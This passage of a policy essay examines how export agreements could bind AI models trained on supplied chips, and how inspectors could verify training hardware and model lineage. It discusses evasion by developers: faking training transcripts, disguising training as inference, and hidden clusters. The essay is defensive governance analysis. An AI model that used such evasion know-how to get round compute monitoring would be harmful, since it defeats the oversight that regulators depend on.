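The table shows how the two approaches differ in particular cases. It leaves out other export controls and assumes that all the training takes place in Norway, on controlled chips and above the 12-million threshold.

| Case | Weights control of 2025 | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents the chips and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations | No licence, because the model is too small | Licence for the chips |
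| A Norwegian company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for itself and sends a private copy to India | Licence for the weights | No licence |
| A Chinese company orders a model of that size from the Norwegian company | Licence to send the weights to China | Licence for the chips, on the law firms' reading |
| The Norwegian company publishes its own model | No licence | No licence |
| A thief copies the private weights and sells them abroad | The copy is still subject to US rules | No condition on the copy |

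Access to chips is easier to police than trained weights, and it can be policed before a model exists. A data centre has an address, an electricity bill and a customer list, and its operator can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run. An exporter can ask to see the data centre's customer checks, and if the data centre refuses, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping the chips.

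The weakness of section 744.24 is that it puts no condition on a model once training is finished. If a Chinese company finished training a model on rented chips in October 2026, it can now fine-tune the model, sell it or give it to the army without asking BIS, provided it does so on hardware outside American control. The old rule would have covered a large enough model wherever the file went, although BIS would have struggled to find the file or prove where it came from.

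Nuclear suppliers control who may use the items they supply and also place obligations on what is produced with them. For AI, the United States has given up its claim over model weights trained on supplied chips and now controls only who may use the chips.

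## Could an agreement bind models trained on supplied chips or cloud compute?

The rescinded American rule claimed authority over foreign models without anyone's agreement. A supply agreement would work differently, because the buyer's government would accept conditions on future models before the chips arrived. No government appears to have published such a promise. The following clause is only an illustration, modelled on section 123 and the US-UK agreement:

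> The recipient shall use any covered model produced through the use of supplied computing only for permitted purposes. It shall protect the model's weights by the agreed measures and shall not publish or transfer them without the supplier's consent. It shall give the supplier access to the records and sites needed to confirm compliance. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

"Supplied computing" would mean both chips the supplier sells and computing power it rents out. Drafters would spend most of their effort deciding what counts as "use" and which models are "covered".

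### Which use of the chips counts?

The main training run is the easy case because it sets the weights from scratch. Fine-tuning is less clear. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that carries no obligation to the supplier and fine-tunes it on supplied chips with 10^22 operations. The chips produced the new weights, but nearly all of the model's ability came from the original model. A drafter would probably want the clause to apply only above a minimum amount of computing. The original model would stay free of the obligation either way, because fine-tuning leaves its file unchanged.

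The clause has to expressly cover any model that a developer makes by fine-tuning an obligated model on hardware from elsewhere. Otherwise, a few hours of extra training would end the obligation. Nuclear agreements handle the similar problem with nuclear material by using phrases such as "subsequent generations".

Generating training data also has to count, at least sometimes. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the weights towards the successful ones. Producing the attempts can take more computing than adjusting the weights. If the clause counted only the adjustments, a developer could do the larger part of the work on supplied chips and the rest elsewhere. The amounts are easy to estimate. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so a model with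 100 billion weights that writes a trillion tokens uses

2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 operations.

Developers also do many trial runs and discard the weights. Engineers learn from these runs, but the runs contribute nothing directly to the final model's weights. Counting them would be closer to imposing an obligation on know-how, and a drafter who wanted a workable clause would leave them out.

Running a model on a supplied chip should not by itself trigger the clause. Section 123 covers material "used in" a supplied reactor, and a drafter who copied those words would bind every model run on a supplied chip, however briefly. The nuclear wording makes sense because irradiation changes the uranium, but running a model does not change its weights. A supplier worried about how customers run models can put conditions on the chips instead, as section 744.24 now does.

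### Sixty percent of a model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations on supplied chips and 4 × 10^25 on chips from another country. At the speed assumed earlier, the training on supplied chips would take about 4,800 chips running for a year. The table compares four rules as applied to this model, the same model after further training, and a model that barely used the supplied chips. The third rule replaces the share in the second with a fixed amount.

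| Rule | 6 × 10^25 supplied, 4 × 10^25 other | The same model after 3 × 10^25 more on other chips | 10^23 supplied, 10^26 other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use binds the model | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Bound if at least half the training compute is supplied | Bound (60%) | Free (46%) | Free (0.1%) |
| Bound if supplied chips did at least 10^25 operations | Bound | Bound | Free |
| Obligation in proportion to supplied compute | 60% | 46% | 0.1% |

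The any-use rule is the simplest to state and follows the nuclear rule for equipment, but it gives a supplier a veto over a model even if the supplier provided only a thousandth of the training compute. Buyers would then avoid using supplied chips for important projects, which would defeat the commercial purpose of selling them.

A share test is more moderate, and American export rules already contain one. WilmerHale notes that BIS treats chips as exported on behalf of a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Applied to models, though, a share test would let a developer escape the obligation by training the model further on other chips. In the example, more than 2 × 10^25 further operations would bring the supplied share below half, and the developer might want to do that training anyway.

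A fixed amount avoids this problem because later training can't reduce the number of operations that supplied chips have already done. But a figure such as 10^25 goes out of date as training methods improve, and a developer could stay just below it with each of several suppliers unless the suppliers agreed to add their amounts together. Two suppliers could also have valid claims on the same model. The other country's chips did 4 × 10^25 operations here, so if it had the same clause, the developer would need permission from both governments to send the model abroad. The United States and Britain can let another supplier exercise overlapping rights, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to do so.

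The proportional rule doesn't work for trained models, although it looks the fairest. If 60 of 100 kilograms of plutonium are obligated, the operator can set aside any 60 kilograms under the supplier's conditions and use the other 40 as it likes. Nobody can divide a model's weights this way, because each training step adjusts weights throughout the model, and every later step on other chips starts from the resulting values. No 40 percent of the file comes from the other chips alone, and an arbitrary 40 percent of the weights usually wouldn't function as a model.

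Dividing up the copies doesn't help either. If 60 of 100 copies were obligated, the developer could do everything it wanted with one of the other 40. Some fine-tuning methods are a partial exception because they store their changes in a small separate file called an adapter. An agreement could bind the adapter and leave the parent model free, but a full training run produces no separate part like this.

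A proportional rule could work for something divisible, such as money. For example, a supplier could take a royalty on 60 percent of the model's revenue. But restrictions on use, security and transfer apply either to the whole model or to none of it.

### The duties and their end

A list of banned uses would be clearer and easier to apply than a limit to "peaceful purposes". That phrase caused trouble even with plutonium, which has few uses, and a general-purpose model has thousands. A defence ministry might use one to translate manuals or to choose targets. The agreement could also make exceptions for routine office work, similar to the US-UK exception for grid electricity.

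The duty to secure the weights is probably the most valuable, because it is preventive. The recipient could agree to keep the weights encrypted, limit how many staff can copy them and record each copy. The consent rule would have to treat publication as a transfer to everyone. The rule could include a list of approved destinations, as Britain's nuclear agreement does, so that a company would not need a new permit for each customer.

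The nuclear grounds for ending an obligation don't fit a model, because weights can't be used up or diluted. But they become less important as other models catch up. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. An agreement could therefore end the obligation once anyone could download an equally capable model. At that pace, the obligation on an ordinary commercial model might last a year or less. This would spare the supplier from tracking thousands of obsolete files, but the comparison would have to cover dangerous abilities separately, because a model trained to design toxins could be mediocre at everything else and still need protection.

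### Sold chips and rented compute

A buyer who owns the chips can run any program on them, and the supplier learns about it only if the buyer reports it or an inspector visits. A cloud provider can see how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and can stop the work at any point. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that direct sales "surrender both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders," and argues that the United States should therefore favour American-run cloud services over chip sales in countries that are not close allies.

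That overstates the legal position since November 2026, because BIS now claims continuing authority over the use of installed chips. But a legal claim doesn't let BIS see what happens inside a data centre, so IFP's point about visibility still holds. BIS partly addresses this by presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers. A clause on models could similarly presume that a large model was trained on supplied chips unless the developer's records showed otherwise.

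A supplier that rents out compute can also write the conditions into the customer's contract and require the customer to keep the finished weights in the supplier's data centre. The customer can still earn money from the model, because users reach it over the internet, and the supplier can switch it off if the customer breaks the terms. The supplier loses most of this control once the customer downloads the weights.

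Customers may also want protection from the provider. IFP recommends confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data hidden while a chip processes it, to reassure buyers who worry about foreign access. But a provider that can't see the data will find it harder to tell a large training run from other heavy use. The two governments would have to decide what the provider could still measure, such as chip-hours.

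### What the Gulf deals require

The American chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which President Trump announced in May 2025, would have been a natural place for a clause on models. Media reports said the UAE could buy 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted soon afterwards that nobody outside the negotiations knew what rights the United States would keep over the use of the chips, who could access the data centres remotely or what penalties would follow a violation.

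Some of the UAE terms are now public. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. State-owned corporations don't qualify automatically. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists the approved companies:

- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI;
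- G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

BIS expects the two Emirati companies to become American companies by that date or apply again. If they become American, the US government would have legal authority over the owner of the chips, and perhaps less need for a promise about the models. Approval doesn't override the rules on prohibited uses and users. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) confirms that those rules now include the limits on serving Chinese companies remotely. The supplement puts no condition on a model that an approved company trains.

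The Federal Register notice does include one promise about products, in an older part of the rules. Under a licence exception for certain software and technology, the exporter must first get a written assurance from the recipient covering re-export of both the item and its "direct product". So American officials already ask private buyers for promises about what they make. But the assurance applies to technology and software, not chips, and "direct" limits it to the immediate product, so later generations of products would probably fall outside it.

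Much less is public about Saudi Arabia. The Middle East Institute reports that the kingdom won final approval for tens of thousands of chips in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the licences for both countries reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for each dollar spent at home. The licences are not public and could contain stricter terms. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied both partnerships and found significant gaps, including in governance frameworks and oversight mechanisms.

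In their 123 agreements, both countries accepted conditions on any plutonium they might make in an American reactor, but neither has publicly accepted conditions on models it trains on American chips.

### Proposals for stricter supply agreements

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered chip export rules closer to the nuclear pattern. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, citing Reuters, describes a draft that would have required assurances between governments for foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips. For 200,000 chips or more, the department considered requiring investment in American data centres or security guarantees. Tom's Hardware adds that buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose how they used them and admit American inspectors. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and a former official attributed the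 withdrawal to disagreement within the administration.

Outside government, *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposed legal guarantees from the host government, American consent before anyone passes the chips on, regular reports on their location, and limits on Chinese customers who train advanced models remotely. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) would add tracking devices and make each year's shipments depend on compliance with the terms of earlier ones. Hussain also notes that the UAE has the Gulf's only dual-use export control system, which it modelled largely on nuclear technology-sharing.

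Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. O'Keefe proposed that a group of states led by the United States regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with others and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The proposal applies the nuclear bargain at the level of national policy. Like the conditions listed by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, it doesn't rest on a separate obligation that follows each model from holder to holder, so the model clause goes further than any of these plans.

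### What could replace the right of return?

Requiring a recipient to return a model achieves nothing, because the recipient can keep a copy, which it can't do with plutonium. A drafter would have to require deletion instead, or find some other way to deter a breach.

Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has obtained several orders that require companies to destroy models or algorithms built on improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with faces from public datasets and used the result to develop facial recognition technology. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms that it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information.

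Those words amount to an any-use rule. The FTC didn't try to work out how much of the model's accuracy came from users' data and how much from the public datasets. Its 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, used similar wording for algorithms derived from children's data collected through a weight-loss app. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid reached at least one step beyond the original holder, because it also required the company to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them.

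The FTC's deletion orders suggest that a legal text can identify a model by what went into it. They offer less help with enforcement. The FTC relies mainly on written statements from the company, backed by the threat of penalties for false ones. Those penalties matter to an American business with executives and bank accounts in the country, but they would do little to deter a foreign government that had decided to keep a model. The orders were also settlements, so no court tested the deletion terms against a determined opponent. And they punished the misuse of data, whereas a developer that trained on supplied chips would have obtained its data and hardware lawfully.

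Other measures could make up for some of this. The supplier could require from the start that covered weights stay in a data centre run by the supplier. Just Security mentions "data embassies", under which data stored in a Gulf data centre would come under American jurisdiction, and weights could be stored on the same basis. The recipient could also deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it broke the agreement.

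The threat to stop future supplies may matter most. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call it the government's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. The threat would work against a company that wants to train a new model every year, but would do little against one that only needs to run the model it already has, which takes far fewer chips.

### Seeds that carry a contract

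Seeds raise the same problem, because plant breeders who receive a handful can grow as many more as they want. Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty), public gene banks supply seed samples of major crops to breeders around the world. Each sample comes with a standard contract, which the treaty's members adopted in 2006.

The contract defines a "product" as plant material that incorporates the sample "or any of its genetic parts or components" and is ready for sale. Under a footnote, a pedigree or a record of gene insertion can serve as evidence of incorporation. Breeders already keep pedigrees for commercial reasons, so the definition relies on existing records. It excludes crops sold for food, feed or processing, so nobody owes anything on bread made from them. A clause on models would need a similar exclusion for the text and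 software that a model produces in ordinary use.

A breeder that passes on unfinished material must use the same contract and identify the original sample. This partly addresses a weakness of private contracts, which bind only those who sign them. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization can also start proceedings over a breach on behalf of the treaty system, though it is not a party to the individual contract.

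The main obligation under the contract is payment. A company that sells a product and restricts others from using it for research and breeding, for example through a patent, owes 0.77 percent of its sales. If others may breed from it freely, payment is voluntary. The rate is the same whether the sample was a parent of the new variety or a distant ancestor, even though after ten crosses with unrelated plants, less than a thousandth of a variety's genes would on average come from the sample. The drafters could easily have made the payment proportional to ancestry, but they chose not to measure it.

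The payments have been small. The treaty's fund announced its first payment based on seed sales in 2018, twelve years after the contract was adopted. Nunhems, a vegetable seed company, paid $119,083 for ten varieties. At a rate of 0.77 percent, that implies about $15 million in sales, although gene banks had sent out millions of samples by then. Slow breeding explains part of the delay, and the exemption for freely available varieties explains more of it. Companies can also avoid the gene banks by working from their own collections or using published genetic sequences.

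A compute supplier could copy the seed system's pedigree rule and the contract that accompanies each transfer. But a breeder that hides an ancestor saves at most a small percentage of its sales, while a developer that hides its use of supplied chips could escape a veto over its main asset. The seed system also offers little guidance on security, because it exists to spread material widely.

### Objections to binding the model

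Governments that want their own AI would object that the clause gives a foreign power a veto over national infrastructure, and they could cite a recent example. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Access to one of them returned on 1 July. According to the National Law Review, President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June about the damage if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next".

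An agreement could improve on that episode, since it would state in advance when the supplier may refuse consent and could require consultation first. The US-UK nuclear agreement does both. The supplier could also accept the same duties for its own models, as the United States did for uranium enriched with Urenco's centrifuges. These terms would make the veto more predictable, but the recipient would still need foreign permission to give away a model its own engineers built. Writing about much lighter commitments, IFP already finds that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

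Buyers might also go elsewhere, though in 2025 this was not much of a threat. Just Security cited estimates that China would make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, fewer than the UAE alone hoped to buy from Nvidia, and the first announced deployment outside China involved only 3,000. Chinese output may have grown since then. The longer-term answer is for chip exporters to agree on common conditions of sale, as nuclear exporters did in the 1970s. China would have to join them, or at least be unable to supply much.

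A common policy on chips still wouldn't stop a buyer from downloading a model. A government that disliked the clause could adapt a Chinese open-weight model on a small cluster, and the clause would apply only if supplied chips did enough of the computing. According to the National Law Review, roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are built on Alibaba's Qwen family. The buyers most likely to accept the clause are therefore the few who want to train very large models from scratch.

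The clause would also cover independent work, as the rescinded rule did, and the developer may compete with companies from the supplier's country. In the nuclear trade, by contrast, a reactor vendor rarely wants to sell what the buyer's reactor makes. OpenAI and Google would gain if Washington delayed a rival's exports. A drafter could partly remedy this by requiring objective evidence of a threat before the supplier refused consent, as the US-UK agreement does for suspending consent to reprocessing, and by setting the threshold high enough to exclude weather forecasting, medical research and most university projects.

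Even a narrow clause would require the developer to open its training records to a government with close ties to its competitors. A company might be more willing to show them to a neutral inspector than to the supplier, much as India let the IAEA stay at Tarapur while disputing the American claim to a veto.

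## How could anyone show which hardware trained a model?

Plutonium carries physical evidence of how it was made, so investigators can examine its origin without the producer's cooperation. In *Experimental validation of a nuclear forensics methodology for source reactor-type discrimination*, Osborn, Glennon and colleagues tested a way to identify the type of reactor that produced a sample by measuring the proportions of plutonium isotopes and of the fission products that remain after chemical separation. However, reactors that make weapons plutonium from natural uranium leave very similar mixtures, and investigators may need genuine samples from the suspected reactors for comparison.

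Finished weights are not known to carry a comparable mark of the hardware that trained them. Different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, though. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes one calculation that gives 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. Over a whole training run, such differences can add up to different weights. But the weights also depend on the data, its order, the random starting values and the software. To isolate the chip's effect, an investigator would probably need a second run that matched the first in everything else. Nobody appears to have published a way to identify the chip from the finished weights alone.

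The closest research is about identifying the chips that run a model. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) showed that tiny deviations in a model's predictions can reveal the hardware platform that computed them, and *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) applied the same idea to GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. But if a developer trains a model on one type of chip and runs it on another, the deviations reveal the second type. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), they also identify only the GPU model, not the individual GPU.

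Knowing the type of chip would sometimes be enough, for instance if one country's companies design every chip of that type. But it would not show whether the chips were supplied under a particular agreement or smuggled. For now, someone has to record which chips trained which weights during training.

### Re-running part of the training

A training transcript is a record of a training run. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. An inspector could repeat the whole run and compare the result, but that would take as much computation as the original training.

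*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed checking only parts of the training run, using hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore give the inspector hashes of its checkpoints, keep the checkpoints secret, and wait for the inspector to choose which ones to examine.

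Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed a similar check to settle disputes over who owns a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how it works:

1. The inspector checks that the starting weights look random, since a developer could otherwise start from a model it had not declared.
2. The inspector picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
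3. For each pair, the inspector loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The two results rarely match exactly because of the rounding differences, so the inspector has to allow some error. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure it as

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance the weights moved in the two runs.

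If the weights moved 10 units in both runs and the results are 0.1 units apart, the error is 1 percent. A strict limit on the error rejects some honest segments, and a loose one accepts some false ones.

Other researchers had found ways to fool the 2021 check, and Choi and colleagues added two defences. The first derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. If a developer later alters one document in the declared data, the required order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints. The second relies on a model doing slightly better on text it has just seen. An inspector can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that supposedly came just before it, without any training.

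These new tests use 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any segments the inspector re-runs. They caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning, but Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests are provably secure. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the largest model they examined had about a billion. The first defence requires the data to exist before training begins, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its data during training.

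### How many segments are enough?

Suppose a transcript has 400 segments and 10 percent of them are false. An inspector who re-runs a random 5 percent makes 20 checks. Each check has a 90 percent chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

If the same run is divided into 1,200 shorter segments, checking 5 percent means 60 checks, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^60 ≈ 99.8 percent. The inspector re-runs the same amount of training in both cases. The number of checks matters most, provided that the developer can't predict which segments the inspector will choose.

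| Assumption | 20 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of segments are false, and a re-run always exposes them | 88% | 99.8% |
| 10% are false, but a re-run exposes only half of those it tests | 64% | 95% |
| 1% are false, and a re-run always exposes them | 18% | 45% |

Sampling usually catches large deceptions but often misses small ones. If one honest segment in a thousand fails by accident, about 6 percent of 60-segment inspections of honest developers will produce at least one false alarm, so an inspector would want to repeat a failed segment before acting on it.

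Checking a large model this way takes considerable computation. Five percent of the 6 × 10^24 operations in the earlier example is 3 × 10^23, which would occupy 1,000 chips for almost nine days. Shorter segments would require fewer operations for the same number of checks and would keep rounding errors smaller. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that in fine-tuning the error grew with the length of the recomputed sequence, though it stayed small in every training setup tested. But shorter segments also require more frequent hashing, which slows training, and more checkpoints to store. Shavit notes that one checkpoint may take up terabytes.

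*SciCheck* (November 2026) reduces the number of checkpoints a developer must store. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer combines the hashes of all checkpoints from that pass into a single hash and posts it on a ledger. A random draw then selects some segments, and the developer can delete the rest. A large language model may see most of its data only once, so its developer would have to post hashes more often than once per pass.

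Cryptography offers an alternative in which the inspector never sees the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer produces a mathematical proof that it carried out each training step correctly. For a small adapter, each proof took about 17 seconds to produce and under 8 milliseconds to check on a laptop. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. That is feasible for a small fine-tune, but the method depends on changing only a small adapter, and proofs for full training take much more computation.

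None of these checks shows which chips trained the model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reproduced training runs between every pair of three different GPU types. That helps an inspector who doesn't own the developer's type of chip, but it also makes a successful re-run weak evidence of which hardware was originally used. A developer could train on American chips, write "Huawei" in the transcript and pass every check. The transcript can establish how much computing a model took, but an obligation based on supplied chips also needs evidence from the chips or the data centre.

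### Fingerprints recorded by the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal would supply that evidence. Each chip used to train a model holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause training, compute a hash of those weights and store it where the owner can't alter it. The owner would keep a copy of the weights.

An inspector would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. The inspector would test the transcript by re-running parts of the training. A developer that faked the transcript would have to invent a training history that produced exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks this would be very hard but has not proved it.

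The number of chips to inspect depends on q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a hash from the run in question:

chips to inspect = log(1 − chance of detection) ÷ log(1 − q).

If an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a 30-day training run of about 10^25 operations needs about 3.8 percent of them at the chips' full theoretical speed. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips in the run will have saved at least one by the end, so about 3.6 percent of the owner's chips will hold a hash from the run. For a 90 percent chance of detection, the inspector has to examine a little over 60 chips a month. Shavit's table gives 771 a year. For a run of about 10^26 operations, 60 a year would be enough.

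Shavit estimated that catching a 10^25 FLOP training run would take 232,000 chip inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

This would suit an obligation well because it ties particular weights to a serial number. The hashes could also show how much of the training took place on supplied chips. Training with 10^25 operations would leave about 29,000 hashes if each chip ran at the speed assumed earlier and recorded one hash every ten days, and an inspector could estimate that total from a sample. A chip that only ran the finished model would also hold its weights, so the inspector would have to look for matches with intermediate checkpoints, which normally exist only because of training.

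No chipmaker appears to sell chips with this kind of logging, and many older chips lack the security features it needs. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat the protection on any chip, so inspectors would also have to look for tampering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready.

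Some of the components exist. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start so that someone elsewhere can verify it. The signed measurement could show that a genuine chip started an approved training program, but the program would still have to record the weights.

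For developers that don't want to open their records to a foreign government, Shavit suggests doing the comparison on a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of its files and later loads the files themselves onto the cluster, which reports whether the tests passed. This protects trade secrets, but someone has to build the cluster and equip it with hardware that can reproduce the training.

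### Recognising training from outside

Chips also do work such as weather modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to separate it from AI training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before.

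They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use of a model. An improved detector caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases, even though it had not encountered that disguise before. This partly answers an objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which noted in April that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tested evasion, using more than 100 hours of readings from the hardware's own sensors.

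These results are encouraging, but they come from a single H200, whereas a data centre has thousands of chips running a mixture of jobs. An accuracy of 97 percent on five-second samples could produce many errors over months of monitoring, unless the inspector combined many readings. More importantly for an obligation, the power draw shows that a chip was training a model, but not which one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connections. A device at the boundary would hash and time-stamp all data entering or leaving, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This could reveal undeclared work without any change to the chips, but the design is still only schematic.

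### What the supplier already knows

A cloud operator's usage and billing records are useful evidence even without new devices. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose audits that use these records to estimate how much computing each customer does. They rate these audits as moderately effective and think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could start using the report's methods within about a year.

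A customer that rents 10,000 chips for 17.4 days receives a bill for about 4.2 million chip-hours. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is 6 × 10^24 operations. If each can run at 10^15, the total could be as high as 1.5 × 10^25. The bill therefore establishes only a maximum, because the actual total depends on how efficiently the customer used the chips. It also doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones or served users.

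The records are stronger evidence when combined with a transcript. If the developer deposits hashes of its checkpoints with the cloud operator during the rental, the operator can confirm when each checkpoint existed and how many chips the developer was using at the time. The operator doesn't need to see the weights, so this would work even with confidential computing. This alone would not rule out that the developer trained the model elsewhere and only deposited the hashes with the operator.

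A chip seller knows much less. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and a large network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are generally not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS has records of shipments, but most buyers don't have to keep an inventory of the chips they hold. Certain approved data centres must keep one and report twice a year.

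Even an on-site inspection may not establish where the chips are. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of a scheme to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with copied serial-number labels to deceive inspectors. Attestation would help, because a dummy server can't produce a valid signature.

| Question | Seller of chips | Cloud operator |
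|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips now? | Knows the first buyer, but may lose track after a resale | Knows, because it runs the data centre |
| How much computing did a developer use? | Depends on the buyer's reports or an inspection | Has chip-hours for each customer |
| Was the developer training a model? | Can't tell without logging or sensors | Can often tell from patterns of use |
| Which model did the training produce? | Needs a transcript and chip logs | Needs a transcript, or access to the weights |
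| Did the developer also train elsewhere? | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |

The customer checks required by section 744.24 will give chip sellers somewhat more information about who uses a data centre, but not about the models trained there.

### Training that nobody declared

Every method so far works only on chips that inspectors or cloud operators know about. A developer could declare one training run, pass every check and train another model on a hidden cluster. It could also divide the work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part.

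Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many of the chips already sold. If even one in a thousand of the ten million chips in his estimate were missing, the missing chips would be enough to build the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example.

Proposals for international limits on AI include searching for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts the IAEA's framework and includes inspections for hidden clusters, though training spread over many small sites remains a problem. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site verification of declared clusters and the re-running of some of their declared work. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them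 off.

A supplier enforcing an obligation has an easier task than the inspectors of such a treaty, because it only has to account for the chips it supplied, not every chip in the world. Suppose a developer claims that it trained a new model entirely on Chinese chips. If logs show how all the developer's American chips were used during those months, the United States has little reason to doubt the claim. If 3,000 of them have no records for that period, the presumption suggested earlier would apply, and the developer would have to show that the supplied chips were not involved.

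An honest developer might find that difficult, because a transcript doesn't identify the hardware. The developer's best evidence would be logs from the Chinese chips, and the United States would have to trust those logs. The presumption also wouldn't help with smuggled chips or chips rented under another name, because the supplier wouldn't know the developer had them.

The evidence also stops when the weights leave the monitored chips. If someone copies them and trains them further on other hardware, the new file has a different hash and doesn't appear in the old logs. Connecting it to the original then depends on tests that compare the two models.

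## How could anyone show that one model descends from another?

A hash can identify only exact copies of a model. To connect a fine-tuned model to its parent, an investigator has to measure how similar the two models are and decide whether the similarity could have arisen without copying. Some lineage tests need both sets of weights, while others need only the suspect model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to words.

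### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights, so two developers who separately use the same design and data produce models that differ internally, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes each of the parent's weights only slightly. A weight test checks whether two models' weights resemble each other in a way that only a common starting point would produce.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on how a model's internal units are numbered. Each layer of Meta's smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 of these units, and their order depends on the random values training starts from. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their numbers match. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 5,000 still resembles the parent's unit 5,000, but in an independently trained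 model its best match could be anywhere in the layer. This gives an exact p-value, the probability that two independent models would agree at least this well by chance.

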